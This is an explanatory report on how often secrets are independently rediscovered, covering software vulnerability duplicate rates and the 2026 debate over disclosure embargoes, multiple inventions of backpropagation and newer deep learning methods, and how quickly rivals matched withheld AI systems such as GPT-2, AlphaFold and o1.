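A constant hazard fits the lifetimes fairly well. With a constant hazard and an average lifetime of 6.9 years, a quarter of exploits would be lost within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three-quarters within 9.6. The estimates taken directly from the data were 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no type of vulnerability or software that lasted significantly longer than the others, but their sample was too small to rule out such differences.

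### Duplicate bug reports

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined reports to software developers of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many of these at least two parties had reported independently.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
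| Android phone system | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These corrected figures come from a revised version of the study, published in October 2017 after Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. The first version, published that July, used more than 4,300 records and gave a range of 15 to 20 per cent. Some of its duplicates were reports that Google's automatic testing system had generated twice, or that one person had submitted more than once.

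Even the revised data miss some collisions. In April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so the table leaves out this collision, the best known of the period.

Herr and colleagues describe their range of 10.8 to 21.9 per cent as the chance of rediscovery within a year. But people have little reason to report a bug after the developer has announced a fix, so the count for each vulnerability usually stops then. If a developer fixes a bug in a month, the data include only rediscoveries reported during that month. Other people would have more time to find a vulnerability that stayed secret and unfixed for a full year.

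The same limit affects the data on timing. More than 60 per cent of the recorded rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 came after more than six months. Rediscovery may be most common soon after the first report, but fixes would produce a similar pattern because rediscoveries stop being recorded once a bug is fixed.

The number of duplicate reports per vulnerability is better evidence that some vulnerabilities are much easier to find than others. If all of Chrome's vulnerabilities had been equally easy to find, about 6 per cent of those with a duplicate report should have had two or more duplicates, but about 20 per cent did. For Android, the expected figure was 12 per cent and the actual figure was about 30. Some of the excess could come from bugs that took longer to fix, which gave people more time to report them.

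### Why the two studies differ

Part of the gap comes from the choice of statistic. The 13.5 per cent implied by the lifetimes of BUSBY's exploits is within Herr and colleagues' range, but the more widely quoted 5.7 per cent is far below it.

The studies also compared different people. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private team had kept secret, while Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw. Private teams may search in different places or use different methods from people who report bugs for a reward, and either difference would reduce the overlap. About 60 per cent of BUSBY's exploits attacked software whose source code was not public, whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source programs.

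Herr and colleagues criticised RAND's data for being small and secret. Only 127 of the 207 exploits had usable dates, and RAND published little more than summary statistics, so other researchers could not check the work. BUSBY also removed about 20 to 30 exploits because they were sensitive. Most were recent and presumably still secret, so leaving them out probably made rediscovery look more common than it was. But BUSBY supplies exploits to governments and benefits if buyers believe exploits last a long time, so its choice of what to share could also have made rediscovery look rarer.

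A government deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret needs to know whether a hostile government has found it too. Neither study could measure that. Ablon and Bogart used public disclosures as a stand-in, which they acknowledged was a "weak assumption". Ablon told CyberScoop (*Zero-day study*) that they could compare BUSBY's collection only with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.

Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of NSA hacking tools, and the developer had fixed it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent, but nobody outside the agency knows how well those five represent its whole stock.

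### Duplicate reports in 2026

By spring 2026, open-source maintainers were receiving far more bug reports from researchers using AI. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" and started a discussion of whether secrecy was still worthwhile. Several maintainers replied that different people were now reporting the same bugs.

Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Duplicates, which had "never happened before", now arrived daily. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel maintainer, wrote that different groups reported the same issue within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026),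 who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once.

Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a serious kernel flaw, one of a pair later called Dirty Frag. Nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw.

These accounts are good evidence that duplicates have become common, but they do not give a rate. The kernel maintainers did not say what share of bugs had a second finder, and Bagnall gave only an impression.

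Some increase in duplicates would follow from the number of reports alone. If n reports are spread at random over M equally findable bugs, the expected number of matching pairs is roughly

n² / 2M

An increase from 2.5 reports a week to 50 means 20 times as many reports and 400 times as many matching pairs. Duplicates could therefore go from very rare to routine even if AI had not made people's searches more alike. For someone keeping one particular bug secret, the hazard of rediscovery would rise only about 20 times.

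Shared tools probably make duplicates even more common, as Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, says in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). But AI models do not all find the same things. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo gave three leading models the same software and the same search system. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by only one.

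The risk of rediscovery in Echo is higher when measured per find than per distinct issue. The three models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it. In 43 of these, or 30 per cent, at least one other model had found the same issue. The risk in practice could be higher, because many people may run the same model repeatedly, or lower, because few of them will be examining the same program at the same time.

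### Rediscovery or reading the fix?

Some apparent rediscoveries happen because a developer has already revealed part of the secret. Linux developers often publish a fix without saying that it matters for security. Someone who finds the flaw by reading the fix has done something closer to reverse engineering than to independent rediscovery.

In the Dirty Frag case, Chen's report was a rediscovery, but the later disclosure that ended the secrecy was not. Kim reported the problem on 30 April, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*, and maintainers agreed to an embargo, which was meant to keep it secret until 12 May while they prepared fixes. On 7 May another developer, who did not know about the embargo, published an exploit. He told iTNews, in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, that he had spotted the flaw in a public code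 change and had not used AI. His disclosure shows how quickly a fix can reveal a secret, and should not count towards the rate of rediscovery.

A vaguer hint can also be enough to find a flaw. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, found that his AI agents could locate a flaw in software he maintained when he told them roughly what it was about. Human experts had similarly told Ablon and Bogart that a skilled developer could find a bug after a hint about which software contained it. AI makes this ability available to many more people. But Madhavapeddy already knew a flaw existed, so his experience does not show how soon someone without the hint would have found it.

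### Should maintainers still use embargoes?

People who keep a bug under embargo assume that few others will find it before a fix is ready, but some maintainers no longer believe this. In May 2026 the Linux kernel project adopted a rule that anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public. *Security bugs*, part of the kernel's documentation, explains that such bugs surface among several researchers, "often on the same day". It still asks finders not to publish the code that triggers the bug.

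Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes now harm security because users remain exposed while maintainers wait. He added that a determined attacker does not need the best model and could run a small one several times. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, similarly argued that attackers can use their own models to find vulnerabilities instead of waiting for a public report, although they must also work out which results are real.

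Stanley's practical reasons for considering immediate publication were that the large number of private reports was causing accidental disclosures and that public reports would let more people help with fixes. He also noted that developers were using public AI services to write fixes for bugs still under embargo. Kroah-Hartman argued that AI companies feed models' output back into later models, which makes the findings public. That would be a leak rather than a rediscovery, and it would probably be too slow to matter during an embargo, because Stanley's colleagues told him that new data took about six months to reach the public models, and his projects kept bugs secret for at most 90 days.

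Those colleagues also objected to calling AI-found bugs trivial to rediscover, because running the models takes time and money, and someone with enough of both could find any vulnerability. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, accepted that anyone could find such a bug in theory, but pointed out that they would still have to look for it, whereas announcing it alerts people who were not looking. iTNews reports that the developer Greg Dahlman said in the same discussion that AI had made bugs much cheaper to find without speeding up fixes to match, and that dropping embargoes would not close that gap.

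Bagnall gave another reason to coordinate fixes. AI makes it easier to turn a fix into an attack, so everyone who uses the software needs the fix at about the same time. That argument holds even if several people already know about the bug, because far more people could exploit it after an announcement.

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon a second finder is likely. Suppose that a bug has a 30 per cent chance of rediscovery in 90 days and that the hazard is constant. Its chance of rediscovery in a week is then only

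1 − 0.7^(7/90) ≈ 3 per cent

If a second person would usually take much longer than a week to find a bug, a week's embargo would give users time to prepare at little extra risk. If someone else instead finds it after one day on average, the chance that nobody else finds it within a week is about one in a thousand. An embargo could then protect users only from people who had not yet found the bug.

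Short embargoes are a reasonable compromise when maintainers can't tell whether a bug is likely to be rediscovered. Under the Linux kernel's documented policy, maintainers can delay releasing a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, if the bug is not already public. The limit does not cover the time needed to write the fix, during which other people can still find the bug.

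## How often were the core methods of deep learning invented independently?

Independent invention has been common in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. At least five people or groups seem to have independently worked out all or most of backpropagation, the central method of deep learning. Several newer methods appeared in two or three papers within weeks of each other. But nobody has counted what share of deep learning methods have more than one inventor, so these cases are better evidence of how rediscovery happens than of how often it does.

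### How backpropagation works

A neural network is a set of nested functions, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Training it requires the derivative of the network's error with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent uses these derivatives to move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

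The smallest useful example has two weights, w₁ and w₂, in two layers:

a = w₁x, h = a², y = w₂h, E = ½(y − t)²

Here x is the input, y the output, t the desired output and E the error. Real networks rarely use squaring between layers, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If x = 2, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and t = 1, then a is 2, h is 4, y is 2 and E is 0.5.

The chain rule of calculus says that the derivative of nested functions is the product of the derivatives of each step. Backpropagation applies it from the output back to the input:

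1. The error changes with y at a rate of y − t, which is 1.
2. Since y = w₂h, the error changes with w₂ at a rate of 1 × h = 4, and with h at a rate of 1 × w₂ = 0.5.
3. Since h = a², h changes with a at a rate of 2a = 4, so the error changes with a at a rate of 0.5 × 4 = 2.
4. Since a = w₁x, the error changes with w₁ at a rate of 2 × x = 4.

Both derivatives are 4. Subtracting 0.03 times the derivative from each weight gives w₁ = 0.88 and w₂ = 0.38. The output is then about 1.18, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.016.

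Working backwards is efficient because the result for h can be reused for every weight in the layers before it. Nudging one weight at a time and running the network again would take a million extra runs for a million weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Philip Wolfe's observation that a careful calculation of a function and all its derivatives usually takes only about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone, however many variables it has.

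Backpropagation needs functions that change smoothly. Many early researchers used artificial neurons that output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The derivative of this step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so backpropagation has no useful gradient to pass back through the network.

### What did each inventor have?

Control theorists developed the first versions of backpropagation. They wanted to steer a vehicle as close as possible to a target. The vehicle's state at each moment depends on its previous state and the current control settings, much as each layer of a neural network depends on the previous layer and its own weights. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 published ways to work backwards from the final result to calculate how each control setting affects it. Stuart Dreyfus derived the method in 1962 using only the chain rule.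 In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990), Dreyfus explained that training a neural network is a standard control problem and that neural network researchers had rediscovered the Kelley–Bryson formulas.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directs the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, regards the work of the early 1960s as a precursor of backpropagation. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he says that these systems used ordinary matrices to calculate derivatives from one layer to the previous one, and did not explicitly address connections that skip layers or the computation that can be saved when most connections are missing. The savings can be large. In a layer with 1,000 units and a million weights, each weight directly affects only one unit, so a full table of each unit's dependence on each weight has a billion entries, of which 99.9 per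 cent are zero. But Schmidhuber concedes that addressing skipped layers and missing connections may have seemed an obvious improvement to the control theorists.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his master's thesis at the University of Helsinki in 1970. He wanted to estimate how tiny rounding errors in a long calculation affect the final answer, which requires the derivative of the answer with respect to every intermediate result. According to Griewank, the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park on a sunny afternoon. His method, now called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, works for any sequence of smooth steps, including one in which a result feeds into several later steps. Suppose that u₂ affects the answer u₄ both directly and through u₃. If dᵢⱼ is the rate at which uᵢ changes directly with uⱼ, the total effect of u₂ is

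d₄₂ + d₄₃d₃₂

If d₄₂ = 2, d₄₃ = 3 and d₃₂ = 4, then d₄₂ + d₄₃d₃₂ = 2 + 12 = 14. Linnainmaa's thesis did not mention neural networks.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. He says he developed backpropagation around 1971, partly by turning Sigmund Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. In his 1974 thesis, he used the method, which he called dynamic feedback, to fit a model that forecast nationalism, and he discussed neural networks only briefly. He described applying it to neural networks in a 1981 conference paper.

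Three more versions followed within a few years. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked the method out in 1982 and published it in 1986 with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. David Parker began working on a similar idea in about 1982 and described it in a 1985 report. Yann LeCun published a related scheme in France in 1985 that passed back desired values for the hidden units (those between the input and the output) instead of derivatives. *Learning Internal Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, says that Parker independently derived a similar rule and calls LeCun's scheme "roughly similar".

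| Inventor | Date | What the version contained | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus | 1960–62 | Derivatives passed back stage by stage, for control problems | Best counted as one invention |
| Ostrovskii and colleagues | About 1965, published 1971 | Reverse differentiation for models of chemical processes | Apparently independent |
| Linnainmaa | 1970 | The general method, for rounding errors | Apparently independent |
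| Werbos | About 1971, thesis 1974 | The general method, for fitting models, with neural networks as a possible use | Uncertain, since he had studied control theory |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 1982, published 1986 | The method for layered networks, with demonstrations | Probably independent |
| Parker | About 1982, published 1985 | A similar method for neural networks | Apparently independent |
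| LeCun | 1985 | A scheme that passes back target values | Apparently independent, but only partly the same |

The date for Ostrovskii comes from Griewank, who also says he rediscovered the reverse mode in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to find a function whose derivatives took a lot of computation. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

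If a rediscovery is a later result that can be used in place of the first, all the versions except LeCun's qualify. An engineer could have used Bryson's formulas to train an ordinary layered network, in which each layer connects only to the next, although a carelessly written program would have wasted a lot of computing on zeros. Linnainmaa's more general version matters for the many modern networks with connections that skip layers.

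The psychologist Rosenblatt, who built early networks called perceptrons, wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but his method should not count as an invention of backpropagation. According to Yuxi Liu's essay on the *backstory of backpropagation*, he used improvised rules to decide which hidden units were responsible for an error, rather than calculating derivatives.

### Did Rumelhart get the idea from Werbos?

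Werbos told an interviewer that he believed backpropagation had spread from him by word of mouth, though he did not accuse anyone of plagiarism. He recalled that a stranger at a party in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had heard of a way to calculate every derivative in a single pass. He had also proposed a neural network project to Charles Smith, an official who later helped to fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart denied that the idea had reached him from Werbos, and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing.

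Rumelhart's account of how he found the method makes independent discovery more likely. He started from a rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had used for networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. He pretended that a network with several layers was linear, worked out how to train it, and then replaced the linear units with smooth curved ones. He recognised the result as gradient descent only afterwards. Someone who had heard about Werbos's method would probably not have needed such a roundabout route. Smith's involvement is circumstantial evidence at best, because nobody has shown that he told Rumelhart anything about the method.

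Liu nevertheless considers Werbos the originator because neural network researchers quickly took up the method after Werbos managed to publish it. That is hard to reconcile with Liu's own account of Rumelhart's work. Werbos has a strong claim to being the first to see what the method could do for neural networks, but this does not mean that others learned it from him.

Werbos may also not have worked independently of the control theorists. He had taken control theory as a minor subject for his master's degree and acknowledged that he could have derived his method from it. Yet one of his examiners was Larry Ho, who had written a 1969 textbook with Bryson that contained a very similar method. By Werbos's account, Ho doubted the idea would work and told him to prove some theorems first. If his account is accurate, even an expert who had the formulas did not recognise them in a new setting.

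### Why did the earlier versions not spread?

The early inventors wrote for readers who were working on other problems. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish, and he published part of it in English only in 1976. Griewank writes that Linnainmaa did not promote his approach as a way to calculate derivatives with little computation, so it got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Werbos called his thesis *Beyond Regression*. Laveen Kanal, an expert in pattern recognition, borrowed a copy in 1975 and let it get buried on his desk. He later wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title had mentioned neural networks.

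Neural network researchers were interested in this problem, but most used units with a sharp threshold. Widrow said his group would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, and that nobody then knew about the smooth units it requires. When Werbos told Marvin Minsky in the early 1970s that smooth units would make it possible to train several layers, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produced only ones and zeros. Minsky and Seymour Papert had argued in a 1969 book that networks with one adjustable layer had severe limits, and doubted that anyone would find a good way to train several.

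Werbos's employers also held back some of his work. He says that a report for the US Department of Defense described backpropagation in detail, but that officials kept it out of the department's document system because it showed that an expensive model could not predict conflict. A 1978 journal article mentioned the method but omitted its technical appendix for lack of space. He then used backpropagation on a natural gas model at the Department of Energy, but did not get permission to publish until about 1986. These are Werbos's own recollections, and he had an interest in explaining why others developed the method without him. But they suggest that an organisation trying to hide an embarrassing result can unintentionally withhold a method too.

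The cost of computing was another obstacle, though people disagree about how serious it was. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, says that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. But Papert told enthusiasts in 1988 that their demonstrations were so small they "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He may have been right about a determined researcher with a good machine. Cheap computing mattered more for persuading doubters, because it let them try the method themselves.

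Hinton also had doubts when Rumelhart told him about backpropagation in 1982. He argued that it would fail to give different hidden units different roles and would get stuck at solutions that were only locally optimal. He preferred Boltzmann machines, networks inspired by statistical physics that he was developing with Terrence Sejnowski. Rumelhart himself lost some interest, and at a meeting in 1983 he chose to talk about something else. Sejnowski tried backpropagation and found it about ten times as fast as the learning rule for Boltzmann machines. After more than a year of poor results with those machines, Hinton spent a weekend writing a program to test backpropagation.

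Hinton nearly gave up on backpropagation after his first test of it, in which a network had to pass eight different signals through three hidden units. He expected the units to form a binary code, and when they did not, he concluded that the method was not much good. He then checked the error and found that it was zero, which meant the network had learned the task.

Hinton's group had backpropagation for about three years before they were convinced it was worth much. A rival who works out a secret method on paper may take just as long to realise its value, unless someone else's success provides a hint.

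### Who deserves the credit?

Schmidhuber's main complaint is about missing citations. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) has only four references, including LeCun but not Kelley, Linnainmaa or Werbos. Schmidhuber argues that people who unknowingly reinvent a method should say so once they learn of the earlier work, and that several of those who republished backpropagation failed to do this even in later surveys.

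The dispute became heated when Hinton received the Honda Prize in 2019. Schmidhuber published a long critique accusing the organisers of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's answer: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the group had not known the history when it first published. Hinton claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said this demonstration made it popular.

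In his reply, Hinton concedes most of what Schmidhuber says about who had the algorithm first. They still disagree about who first showed that a network could learn useful internal representations. Schmidhuber says the Japanese researcher Shun'ichi Amari and a student did this in the late 1960s by training a network with two adjustable layers. Rumelhart accepted that Amari had probably made the discovery too, but said that Amari "didn't do anything with it". Rumelhart also admitted that his group could have searched harder for earlier work.

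Schmidhuber makes similar claims about many later methods. For instance, he describes ResNet as a version of the Highway Network, which his group published in May 2015. ResNet is a very deep network for recognising images that Microsoft researchers published that December. Both networks let information skip past layers, but the Highway Network uses adjustable gates to control how much gets through. The Microsoft team cited the Highway Network and called it concurrent work. They could have had the idea independently and still learned something useful from the Highway Network paper, which came out seven months before theirs.

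The larger the gap between two versions of a method, the more it matters how broadly one defines the discovery. Schmidhuber traces the 2017 Transformer to networks he described in 1991, which learned to rewrite the connections of other networks. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier accepts that some of the ideas existed earlier, but points out that the 2017 paper combined particular forms of attention, training methods and hardware-friendly calculations into something that worked on large collections of real text. A company with only the 1991 idea would still have had most of that work to do, so the idea would have given it a hint about the 2017 design without amounting to a rediscovery.

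### Methods published weeks apart

Some newer methods have much clearer claims to be near-simultaneous multiples, because public preprints give them exact dates.

The variational autoencoder learns to generate new images or other data. One part of the network turns each training image into a range of possible codes, with mean μ and spread σ, and another turns a random code from that range back into an image. A random draw would normally block backpropagation, but writing the code as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from outside the network, lets derivatives pass through μ and σ. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling later noted that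 the DeepMind group worked independently.

In 2022 three groups found a simpler way to train networks that turn random noise into images. They define a path from a noise sample x₀ to a real image x₁, such as the straight line

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁

and train a network to predict the direction of travel at each point, which for this line is x₁ − x₀. To make a new image, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions. Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu called the method rectified flow, Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden called theirs stochastic interpolants, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues called theirs flow matching. The three versions differ in the paths they allow and in how they straighten them, but each could do much the same job.

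Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google Research published speculative decoding in November 2022. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind, which Google's parent company also owned, published the same core idea in February 2023 and said they had developed it independently. The method makes language models faster without changing the probability of what they write. A small model drafts several words, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes little longer than producing one word. If the small model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the large one gives it 0.4, the program accepts the word 80 per cent of the time, so it appears with the large model's probability. After a rejection, the program chooses among words to which the small model gave too low a probability.

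The last pair concerns attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each word with the words before it. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. In February 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both described models that divide the text into blocks and learn to compare each word only with the most relevant ones. If a text has 64,000 words in blocks of 500, a model that picks 16 blocks compares the last word with 8,000 words instead of 64,000. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention also uses summaries of the other blocks and always includes the most recent words, whereas Moonshot's Mixture of Block Attention is simpler.

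| Method | First preprint | Later preprints | Interval from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013 | 16 January 2014 | 27 days |
| Flow matching and its relatives | 7 September 2022 | 30 September and 6 October 2022 | 29 days |
| Speculative decoding | 30 November 2022 | 2 February 2023 | 64 days |
| Learned block-sparse attention | 16 February 2025 | 18 February 2025 | 2 days |

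These intervals are between publications, and the discoveries could have been further apart. Moonshot reported that its method was already serving users of its chatbot Kimi, so its researchers must have had it for some time. The three flow papers appeared at the same conference in 2023, and its submission deadline may have bunched them. A group that has nearly finished a paper will also hurry to release it when a rival publishes. But the dates do limit what withholding a paper could have achieved. If the Google Research team had not published in November 2022, DeepMind would still have had speculative decoding by 2 February 2023.

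### Are rediscoveries getting faster?

Others rediscovered backpropagation well before Rumelhart worked it out. Ostrovskii had it about five years after Kelley's paper, and Werbos had it between one and four years after Linnainmaa's thesis. Rumelhart and Parker seem to have found it at about the same time. Rumelhart came 22 years after Kelley and 12 years after Linnainmaa, so comparing those gaps with the days or weeks between the recent pairs exaggerates how much the time between independent discoveries has shrunk.

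The new methods also resembled older ones. Operations researchers had used the trick behind the variational autoencoder for decades, calling it pathwise derivatives. In 2018, other researchers at Google had published a way for a language model to draft several words and then check them together. Counting from these earlier versions would give gaps of years or decades, as with backpropagation. Some older ideas still took a long time to return. Schmidhuber points out that Stephen Hanson published a method of training with random noise in 1990, more than 20 years before a version of it became popular as "dropout".

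Several features of modern AI should nevertheless make rediscovery faster. Many more researchers work on neural networks than in the 1970s. They measure progress on the same public benchmarks, so they can see the same weaknesses. They also use similar chips, on which a large language model that writes one word at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. This gave both Google groups a reason to look for a way to check several words at once. Preprints quickly give everyone the same starting point, as they did with the image-generation work that preceded flow matching. These causes usually occur together, and a handful of cases can't show how much each one contributes.

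Fast publication can also make rediscovery look quicker than it is. Linnainmaa's thesis reached so few people that someone could still reinvent its method independently 12 years later. A popular preprint now reaches most specialists within days, so only groups that had almost finished by then can count as independent inventors, and the recorded gap is nearly always short. If a company keeps a method secret, others could still rediscover it independently years later.

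The four recent cases are also well known because their papers came out so close together. Even if rediscovery took ten years on average, at a constant hazard rate, about 8 discoveries in 1,000 would be made again within 30 days. Someone who collected only those eight would find an average gap of about two weeks.

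## How quickly do rivals match AI methods that were not published?

Since 2019, rivals have usually matched the performance of a leading AI system within two years, and recently within a few months, even when its developer withheld the model or the method. But these intervals rarely measure independent rediscovery, because in most of the best-known cases the developer had published much of the method, and in others rivals could learn from the product itself.

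A rival matches a capability when its system does as well on some test, but the score does not show whether it rediscovered the method. It may have used a different technique or simply more computing power. It may also have copied, by training on the first system's output, hiring the people who built it or stealing their files. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long and frequently moves between companies with researchers who change jobs.

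### Five systems and the ones that matched them

| System | What its developer had disclosed | Early close match | Interval | Same method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | The design and how to collect the data | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Yes, from the published description |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | The design and the mix of data | Gopher, trained by December 2020 and announced a year later | 7 months, or 18 to the announcement | Largely, and largely published |
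| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Its results and an outline | RoseTTAFold, mid-2021 | About 7 months | Related but different |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | A detailed description | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | Largely, from the published description |
| o1, September 2024 | Its results and the general approach | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Partly, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It released a small version but held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It then released bigger versions in stages, ending with the largest on 5 November. On 22 August, before that final release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, built using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They followed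 OpenAI's paper, which described the network and explained how to gather similar training text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The case shows that OpenAI could keep a trained model to itself for about six months, but not how long it could have kept the method secret, because the paper had already described it.

GPT-3 followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. OpenAI published the method in May 2020 but let customers use the model only through an online service. DeepMind had trained a stronger model, Gopher, by December 2020. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which it built to replicate GPT-3 and let researchers download. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022, concluded that the main obstacle for followers was access to computing power, followed by engineering expertise.

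AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, provides a better test. DeepMind announced its results in November 2020 but gave only an outline of how it worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's network, RoseTTAFold, used related ideas in a different arrangement and was somewhat less accurate. This was rediscovery with a strong hint, since the researchers knew that the problem was solvable and roughly where to look. Epoch compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had shown it was possible.

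DeepMind published a detailed description of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, including step-by-step outlines of the algorithms, but withheld the code and the trained model. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model in September. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another, Boltz-1, in November, a few days after DeepMind made its code available. Both teams adapted the published design, so AlphaFold 3, like GPT-2, is a case of replication.

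### Was o1's method rediscovered?

The most informative case is OpenAI's o1, the first widely used "reasoning model", a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that results improved with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training procedure, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

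DeepSeek released R1, with a paper explaining its method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview. Moonshot published a similar account of its own model, Kimi k1.5, within days. DeepSeek's method has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

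and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Moonshot used a different formula but also rewarded correct final answers. Both companies found that they could do without the more elaborate techniques that many outsiders had guessed lay behind o1, such as searching through a tree of possible steps.

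Several facts suggest that at least part of this was independent. DeepSeek had published the formula above in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. It also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had little reason to flatter a competitor, although "some" could mean that DeepSeek had missed a little or a lot. OpenAI has never published the full method, so outsiders cannot compare the two as historians can compare Cocks's scheme with RSA.

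The 130 days also don't measure unaided rediscovery, because OpenAI's announcement showed every rival that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked. Such a hint directs effort to one idea among many. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to apply its existing formula in this way, although it was already working in the area and so might not have.

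### Copying a model's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can raise a rival's scores without the rival learning anything about how the stronger model was made. DeepSeek raised the scores of smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series by training them on answers from its own model, R1.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics competition (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
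|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student model came within about seven percentage points of R1 in mathematics by imitating R1's answers. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that its developers had rediscovered reinforcement learning for reasoning. The smaller student models fell much further short of R1.

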